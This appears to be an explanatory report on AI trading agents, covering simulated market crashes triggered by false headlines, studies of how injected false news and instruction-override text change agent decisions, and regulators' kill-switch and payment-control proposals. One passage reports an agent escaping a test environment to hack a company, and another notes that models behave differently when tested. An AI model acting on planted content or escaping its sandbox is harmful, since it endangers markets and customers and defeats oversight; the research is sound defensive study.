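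The number of agents needed for a crash is therefore uncertain, but 400 were enough in every setting except the one where agents' decision intervals varied. That exception is important because real agents run on different schedules. The varied intervals spread out the orders and gave value traders time to absorb them, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97 per cent of runs.

Splitting sales had a similar effect. When each agent divided its sale into four orders over one decision cycle, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did in every run. Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022 also did less damage because its algorithm spread the orders over time.

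Mixing the models gave little protection against the headline, since all three usually sold in response to it. It helped more in the crash modelled on 2010, because a third of the agents then ran on Luna, which ignored price falls. Varying the agents' instructions did not always help. When the prompts assigned different investing styles, some Luna agents began to follow price trends, and the smaller selling program now caused a crash in every run with 400 Luna agents.

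It takes more agents to crash a larger market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1 per cent of the agent trading accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, but the comparison makes a crash look easier than it would be, because the 1,500 agents together hold $45 million of one share. By Finder's figures, the average Robinhood agent account had traded only about $8,000 in total, so more than 5,600 such accounts would have to put that whole amount into the same share to match the holding.

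Another limitation is that the model has only one share. Investors cannot sell other assets to buy it when it becomes cheap, so the simulated fall is too deep. A crash also cannot spread to other shares, so the model leaves out some of the damage.

The researchers checked whether reusing earlier answers had distorted the result. They had Luna make a fresh decision for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents' own sales had moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as before.

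### When better models make the same mistakes

If different models made unrelated mistakes, a mixed population of agents would be safer, because some would buy while others sold. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' mistakes are unrelated. Seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value, and compared what was left.

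These remaining responses were more alike between more capable models, with capability measured by general knowledge tests and people's ratings of the models' answers. Coming from the same company did not significantly predict how similar two models' responses were. A firm that switches between leading suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Averaging over many models cannot remove a mistake they share. If each model's remaining response has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of the average over N models is:

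ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for the first term. With 100 models, the variance would be about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if their responses were independent.

The similarity may not be an error, because the scenarios also varied in analysts' views and recent price trends, and capable models may have interpreted that information correctly. Weaker models may also give more random answers, which would lower the correlation between them. The 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would.

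A separate experiment shows when similar behaviour becomes dangerous. Agents traded one share with participants who bought and sold at random. The agents saw an estimate of the share's true value, which rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As agents replaced the random traders, the market price stayed closer to the true value. When only agents traded, the average gap between the price and the true value was about $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

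Every agent then received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In a market of only agents, the average gap between price and true value rose to between five and seven times the gap in a market of only random traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100 per cent with neutral comments to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

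Sonnet, the most capable of the three by the researchers' measures, did worst. This fits their argument, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and Sonnet may simply have followed the comments more faithfully. The test was also severe, because the comments continued for the whole simulation and told agents to trade on the lower estimate. They were also unanimous, while real commentary usually contains some disagreement.

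### How false news changes a single agent's decision

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena studied what makes an individual agent vulnerable. They ran about 10,000 test decisions on 15 US stocks, mostly with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. False news changed 62 per cent of its decisions, while text meant to override its instructions changed 14 per cent. The agent's job is to act on news, so a false report can mislead it without breaking any of its rules.

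The 62 per cent includes any change in the action or the number of shares, so it does not measure losses. Random variation does not explain the changes, because when the researchers repeated 150 decisions without adding false news, none changed.

Larger models resisted some kinds of false information. Five of the strongest attacks had a success rate of 65 per cent against GPT-4o-mini, 44 per cent against GPT-4o and 45 per cent against GPT-5. GPT-4o rejected invented market data that contradicted the real figures it had, but reports of invented company events, which it could not compare with anything, still changed its decision in 93 per cent of cases.

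Adding ordinary news did not help either. A single false report still changed the agent's decision every time, even when the researchers surrounded it with up to 240 other headlines. Those headlines concerned the wider economy and did not contradict the false report, so the experiment did not test corroboration.

Labelling false news as adversarial in a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item labelled this way, but changed its decision in 46 per cent of cases when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. Under these more realistic conditions, the four models tested changed their decisions in 46 to 72 per cent of cases.

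The way several agents work together made the largest difference. All the arrangements in the table ended with the same trading agent.

| Arrangement | Decisions that false news changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who advises the trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report to a coordinator, who advises the trader | 9% |
| Three analysts debate before the trader decides | 74% |

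The false story still appeared in the analysts' or reviewers' work in every run. But with a coordinator, the trader received a cautious summary that compared the story with other evidence. In the debate, analysts repeated the story to one another until they seemed to agree, although they had all read the same news.

The 9 per cent result is promising, but it comes from only 200 test decisions on eight stocks. The researchers also did not show that this arrangement would respond to a true report of a sudden scandal. The result may reflect only general caution, because a trader that receives hedged summaries could ignore real dangers as well as false ones. Wang and Saxena recommend judging any defence by how often it blocks genuine news as well as false news. They did not test corroboration from separate news sources.

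### Where the studies agree and differ

All three studies found that false information can push many agents towards the same trade, and that choosing a more capable model is not a reliable safeguard. Wang and Saxena wrote two of the three, so the studies are not fully independent. None involved real money or a live market, and none tested GPT-6 Sol, the model that TradingAgents now uses by default.

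Their different designs explain why they describe different kinds of harm.

| | Wang and Saxena, simulated market | Ross and colleagues | Wang and Saxena, individual decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | One headline | Misleading comments in every round | One news item per decision |
| Who knows the true value | Value traders | Agents see an estimate, which the comments dispute | Not part of the test |
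| Effect of agents' orders on the price | Grows with the number of agents | Depends on their share of the market | None |
| Result | A crash and quick recovery | A price that stays wrong | A changed decision |
| Safeguards tested | Corroboration, freeze, hard limits, exchange pause | None | Larger models and groups of agents |

In the simulated crash, the price recovers because value traders always know that the share is worth $100. Ross and colleagues include no such traders, so the price stays wrong for as long as the agents believe the comments. A real market would probably fall between the two, because some investors would recognize the mistake but might not have enough money or confidence to buy immediately.

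The studies also differ on whether AI agents can be useful in a market. Ross and colleagues found that agents improved prices when they had an accurate estimate of value. Wang and Saxena's simulated agents had no such estimate and mostly reacted to news and price changes, so they had little chance to improve prices.

The evidence on using different models is also mixed. Ross and colleagues doubt that buying models from several companies will do much to reduce shared mistakes. In the simulated market, a mix of models gave almost no protection against the false headline but made the crash modelled on 2010 less severe. Luna also held through two hoaxes when DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold. A mix of models can therefore help when they respond differently to a signal, but a firm cannot assume they will do so with the next one.

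## Regulators' proposals for autonomous financial agents

Central banks share the concern behind these simulations. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June that AI agents could amplify market stress if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She also said that existing regulation was not designed for autonomous agents, and that involving a person in everything an agent does would probably be unrealistic.

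This does not rule out human approval for some actions, but Breeden did not say which ones should need it. She also raised kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown", but only as something to explore in simulations.

| Subject | What the Bank is doing | What Breeden left open |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Using simulations to study which features of agents cause herding | Whether markets need kill switches, and whether agents could be given public policy goals |
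| Payments | Leading the design of new UK retail payment systems that agents can use | How users authorize many payments at once, and who pays for mistakes |
| Regulation | Discussing accountability with industry and academics | Whether agents need new rules |

### From a possible risk to a research programme

In an April 2025 paper, the Bank treated autonomous AI trading as a plausible future development and warned that AI-based traders might take similar positions. It described its AI work in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee dated 1 April 2026. In its response to the committee's AI inquiry, the Bank also said it was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of financial firms.

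The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, singled out payments and trading as areas where autonomous AI could matter. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, says staff are studying both in depth. But the committee considered these risks less immediate than AI-enabled cyber-attacks, and in some cases more speculative. Trading firms were using autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work.

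The main change since 2025 is that the Bank's committee now asks whether regulators could see and contain the combined behaviour of many agents, as well as whether each firm can control its own models. It has not proposed a rule on either point.

The committee expects that firms may give AI more direct control of trades if it starts to outperform older models in tests. Firms could do this before the evidence is good enough. Some models behave differently in tests than in real use, as Breeden noted. A model may also recognize past events, as Gemini seems to have done with the AP hoax.

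### Project Logos

The Bank's main experiment on herding is Project Logos, run with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and two Innovation Hub centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will simulate a financial market in which some asset managers follow fixed rules and others use large language models. Researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information, divide their money between investments and respond to constraints.

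AI managers may behave alike for reasons other than their use of AI, so comparing them with rule-based managers is useful. Suppose 90 of 100 AI managers sell after a false report. If 88 of 100 rule-based managers also sell, replacing the language models with rules would do little to reduce selling. If only 20 sell, the language models are a much more likely cause.

BIS's poster *Project Logos* lists further aims, including studying how stress amplifies the agents' behaviour and which interventions might change it. The planned outputs are a proof of concept and a report. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results, so the project does not yet provide evidence for or against a kill switch.

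Even good results may not settle that question, because Logos studies how managers allocate a portfolio, which many real managers do over days or weeks. A test of a switch meant to stop a crash within minutes would also need to include unfinished orders, borrowed money and trading in several markets.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has given firms more specific advice. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation published on 10 June, proposed 12 non-binding practices that do not form an international standard. The FSB called them a menu from which firms can choose according to their size and the risk involved.

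One practice in the draft covered human oversight, in which people either approve every decision or intervene only when necessary. Approving every decision suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed. The draft also included kill switches, but only for a firm's own AI. These can shut a system down completely or gradually hand its work back to people.

For agents that move money, the FSB suggested several controls:

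- approval by one or two people for transactions above a set value;
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment;
- a record of every transaction the agent makes;
- an individual identifier for each agent.

The second control is much stricter and would remove most of the speed that makes payment agents useful. The first leaves smaller payments unreviewed, so it also needs a limit on their total.

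In one of the draft's case studies, approval comes earlier in the process. A large bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for signs of fraud, which is too many for people to check. Its AI agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them, and staff approve each rule before the bank uses it. The bank reported that the agent helped cut fraud losses by over 20 per cent compared with the same period a year earlier, though other changes may have contributed. Staff don't have to review signals as they arrive, but a bad rule that they approve could block many genuine payments before anyone notices.

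The FSB also told firms to investigate reviewers who approve nearly everything. A high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, so firms need another way to measure how carefully reviewers check requests. They could add deliberately faulty requests to the queue and block their execution. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the firm can estimate that the check stops about 60 per cent of such errors. It can use that figure to help decide whether requiring approval is worth the delay.

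### What changed in the final version

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents after comments on the draft and growing interest from firms. The FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

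This is compatible with Breeden's view, because an agent would stop for approval only in defined circumstances. Firms still have to choose what triggers a stop. A trigger based on value alone would miss a small transfer to an unknown account, and one based on the agent's own confidence would miss a false headline that the agent rated as very likely to be true.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) adds that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A firm that approved an agent to read invoices would therefore need to assess it again before letting it pay them.

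Surveys can make autonomous trading look more common than it is. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a survey in which 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents reported active use of AI agents. More than half of these respondents were only running pilots, and firms also use agents for customer service and fraud detection. In its draft, the FSB found little evidence that generative AI trades fully autonomously.

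### Payments and retail trading

The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt when AI agents make payments, a consultation Breeden described as forthcoming in June. She identified the main problems as consent, disputes, liability and the risk that companies will build separate systems whose agents cannot deal with one another.

US legislators have concentrated more on retail trading. Democratic House members Bill Foster and Brad Sherman (2026) wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins on 23 June, less than a month after Robinhood let customers connect AI agents to trading accounts. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports eight signatories, while Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* names seven.

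According to Finder, the letter contained 13 questions. The legislators asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether many agents trained on similar data might make the same trades. They also objected that brokers could avoid normal investor protections by describing agents as third-party tools. Orrick reports that they asked whether existing securities laws are enough or Congress needs to act.

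The legislators wanted answers by 31 July. The SEC does not appear to have published a reply by mid-August.

They also urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal about conflicts of interest when firms use predictive software. The proposal might help if a broker's agent encouraged customers to trade too often because the broker earned more from those trades, but it would do little about an agent that has no conflict of interest and acts on a false report.

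In a letter dated 2 June, Senator Mark Warner urged the US Treasury to bring together a broad group to clarify how financial firms may use AI agents (Warner, 2026). He argued that unclear rules hold back innovation and put customers at risk. Companies that want to offer agents may therefore have a reason to support clearer rules, even if they oppose stricter ones.

### Who could trigger a market-wide kill switch

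Breeden did not say who would operate a market-wide kill switch. US exchanges can already halt all stock trading after a large fall in prices. A switch only for AI agents would let people and ordinary trading programs keep trading, so its operator would need to know which orders came from AI.

| Possible operator | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Sees orders as they arrive and can block them quickly | Sees only its own market |
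| Central bank or regulator | Can coordinate several markets | May have only minutes to decide |
| Company that supplies the AI model | Can stop many agents at once | May also stop fraud checks and customer service that use the model |
| Firm that runs the agent | Knows what the agent owns and owes | Cannot see what other firms' agents are doing |

The simulated crash with 400 agents took about four minutes after the false headline, too little time for officials to meet and investigate. An exchange could instead pause agents automatically for a few minutes, without first establishing whether a model was faulty. A regulator could then decide whether to extend the pause. The regulator would need to establish whether a model was faulty, because a longer pause could stop investors from responding to genuine bad news.

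### What would count as evidence

A falling price does not show that AI is the cause, even when AI agents do a large share of the selling, because the same agents may also do most of the buying. The table shows two invented markets with orders to sell 100,000 shares and buy 60,000 in one minute.

| | Agents' sell orders | Agents' buy orders | Sell orders left without agents | Buy orders left without agents |
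|---|---|---|---|---|
| First market | 70,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Second market | 50,000 | 55,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

In the first market, stopping the agents removes the excess of sell orders. In the second, it increases the excess from 40,000 to 45,000 and leaves almost no buyers. A switch that stopped the agents whenever they placed at least half of the sell orders would activate in both markets and worsen the fall in the second.

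The operator therefore needs to compare agents' buying with their selling. After the 2010 crash, researchers used individual account records to separate the two, but the operator of a kill switch would need this information within seconds. Someone could also try to remove competing buyers by placing large sell orders through agents to trigger the switch.

### Which agents it could reach

A broker can block an agent that uses a special connection for AI, but it may not recognize an agent that logs in through a customer's web browser, or a customer who copies an AI model's advice into an ordinary order. A strict switch could encourage people to use these less visible methods.

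Mixed systems raise a similar problem. Many rule-based trading programs already use AI to improve their forecasts, so the switch could stop a large part of the market if it covered them. If it covered only language models, a firm might avoid it by having the model write a trading rule for ordinary software to carry out.

National jurisdiction also limits the switch's reach. A British order would not necessarily bind an exchange in New York, though the same fund may trade in both places. In 2010, a pause in the futures market did not protect individual shares. A switch that covered only one country could likewise leave agents selling related assets elsewhere.

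### Hedges and payments left half done

Suppose an agent has bought £10 million of shares and is selling futures to protect them against a fall. The switch stops it after it has sold £4 million of futures, leaving £6 million of shares unprotected. A further 5 per cent fall would then cost the fund £300,000.

The switch could allow orders that reduce risk, but an exchange cannot easily tell which ones do. The fund's next futures sale would complete its hedge, but a trader who owned no shares could place the same order to bet on a fall. The firm or its broker would have to confirm the order's purpose. Even genuine hedges would add to the selling. If 100 funds were in the same position, they would still need to sell £600 million of futures.

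A gradual handover of the kind the FSB describes would deal with this better than a complete shutdown. The agent would stop opening new positions, and staff would take over the unfinished hedges. But firms would need people who could step in at short notice, and a retail customer may have nobody.

Payments need different treatment because a bank often cannot withdraw one after accepting it. Breeden gives the example of asking an agent to book a holiday. If the switch stops the agent after it has paid £600 for flights but before it pays for the hotel, the customer may lose the room and still have to pay for the flights. The Financial Policy Committee noted that agent payments raise questions about the money needed to handle failed, disputed or reversed payments. Those questions become more pressing if a switch interrupts thousands of purchases at once.

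When an agent is stopped, a reasonable rule would let accepted payments finish and hold the rest until the customer confirms or cancels them. The bank or wallet provider would have to keep the list of pending payments, since the agent might not be able to report what it had been doing.

### Control through payment systems

The same companies could also enforce everyday limits. Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank, argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that financial access may be one of the most effective ways to control AI agents. He was writing on the Bank's staff blog, which does not represent Bank policy.

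His argument starts from existing efforts to control AI through advanced chips. Chips are useful for this because relatively few companies supply them and authorities can detect and restrict their use. Payments are similar because most pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems, which already have to check for money laundering and sanctions violations. Withdrawing an agent's access to payments could work as a kill switch without anyone having to find the computer it runs on.

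Denton lists five possible measures:

1. Require people to register wallets that agents control.
2. Strengthen control of the software connections that agents use.
3. Cap the value or number of payments, or restrict their purpose.
4. Flag unusual activity and refer it for review.
5. Prepare powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations.

People would keep their ordinary financial freedom, while agents would face separate limits that authorities could relax if the danger proved smaller than expected. Denton suggests that a central bank could hold the emergency powers and a consumer regulator could oversee registration. Alternatively, a new authority for AI agents could take on the whole task.

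Caps and purpose limits seem the most practical of these measures because they work before money leaves and do not require anyone to diagnose a crisis. They can also catch small mistakes. Denton cites a journalist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A wallet that required approval for every purchase would have stopped that payment, which a system designed to detect threats to financial stability would miss.

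Registration is the weak point, because an owner can avoid the limits by giving an agent access to an ordinary account. Denton acknowledges that agents could also pay through crypto wallets outside the banking system, but says authorities could still monitor the exchanges where people convert crypto to ordinary money. Such monitoring would not help in a case like Lobstar Wilde's gift, which was complete before the recipient sold any tokens.

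Denton also claims that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale, which is too strong. CNA reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It is not clear that blocking payments would have prevented that.

Control at settlement suits payments better than trades. By the time a share trade reaches settlement, the agent has already agreed to it and may have moved the price. Refusing to settle would leave the other party without the shares or money it expected. Limits on trading agents therefore work better at the broker, before an order reaches the exchange.

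### Whether existing rules are enough

The FSB favours technology-neutral approaches to managing risk, which apply whether or not a firm uses AI. Such rules do not become outdated whenever the technology changes, and they avoid disputes about whether a program counts as AI. The FSB also notes that its guidance does not replace firms' existing legal duties.

Experience with faulty trading software partly supports this argument. US rules on order limits already apply whether a person or a program creates the order. Knight Capital lost money because it had failed to connect some of its controls, and a special rule for AI would not have prevented that mistake.

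Breeden is more doubtful and thinks agents may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. She wants regulators to keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are enough, and the US legislators are asking a similar question. Neither Breeden nor the legislators have proposed a detailed new rule for trading agents, so the disagreement is partly about whether to start preparing one.

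Their case is strongest on who is responsible for losses. Suppose a customer connects an outside AI agent to a brokerage account, and the agent loses $3,000 by selling on a false headline. Under the three legal approaches Denton describes, the customer might be responsible for using the agent, the developer for supplying a defective product, or the broker for providing the platform. Brokers' current terms generally make the customer responsible. *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) shows that the legislators want the SEC to clarify the duties of brokers, developers, and even the agents themselves.

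Existing rules also barely address the combined effect of many firms' agents, since each firm can stay within its own limits while all of them sell. As a modest first step, regulators could require brokers to label orders that arrive through their AI connections and report them to exchanges. Labeling would cost much less than a mistaken shutdown. It would miss agents that use ordinary logins, but it would give regulators some of the evidence they need to judge whether a kill switch could work.
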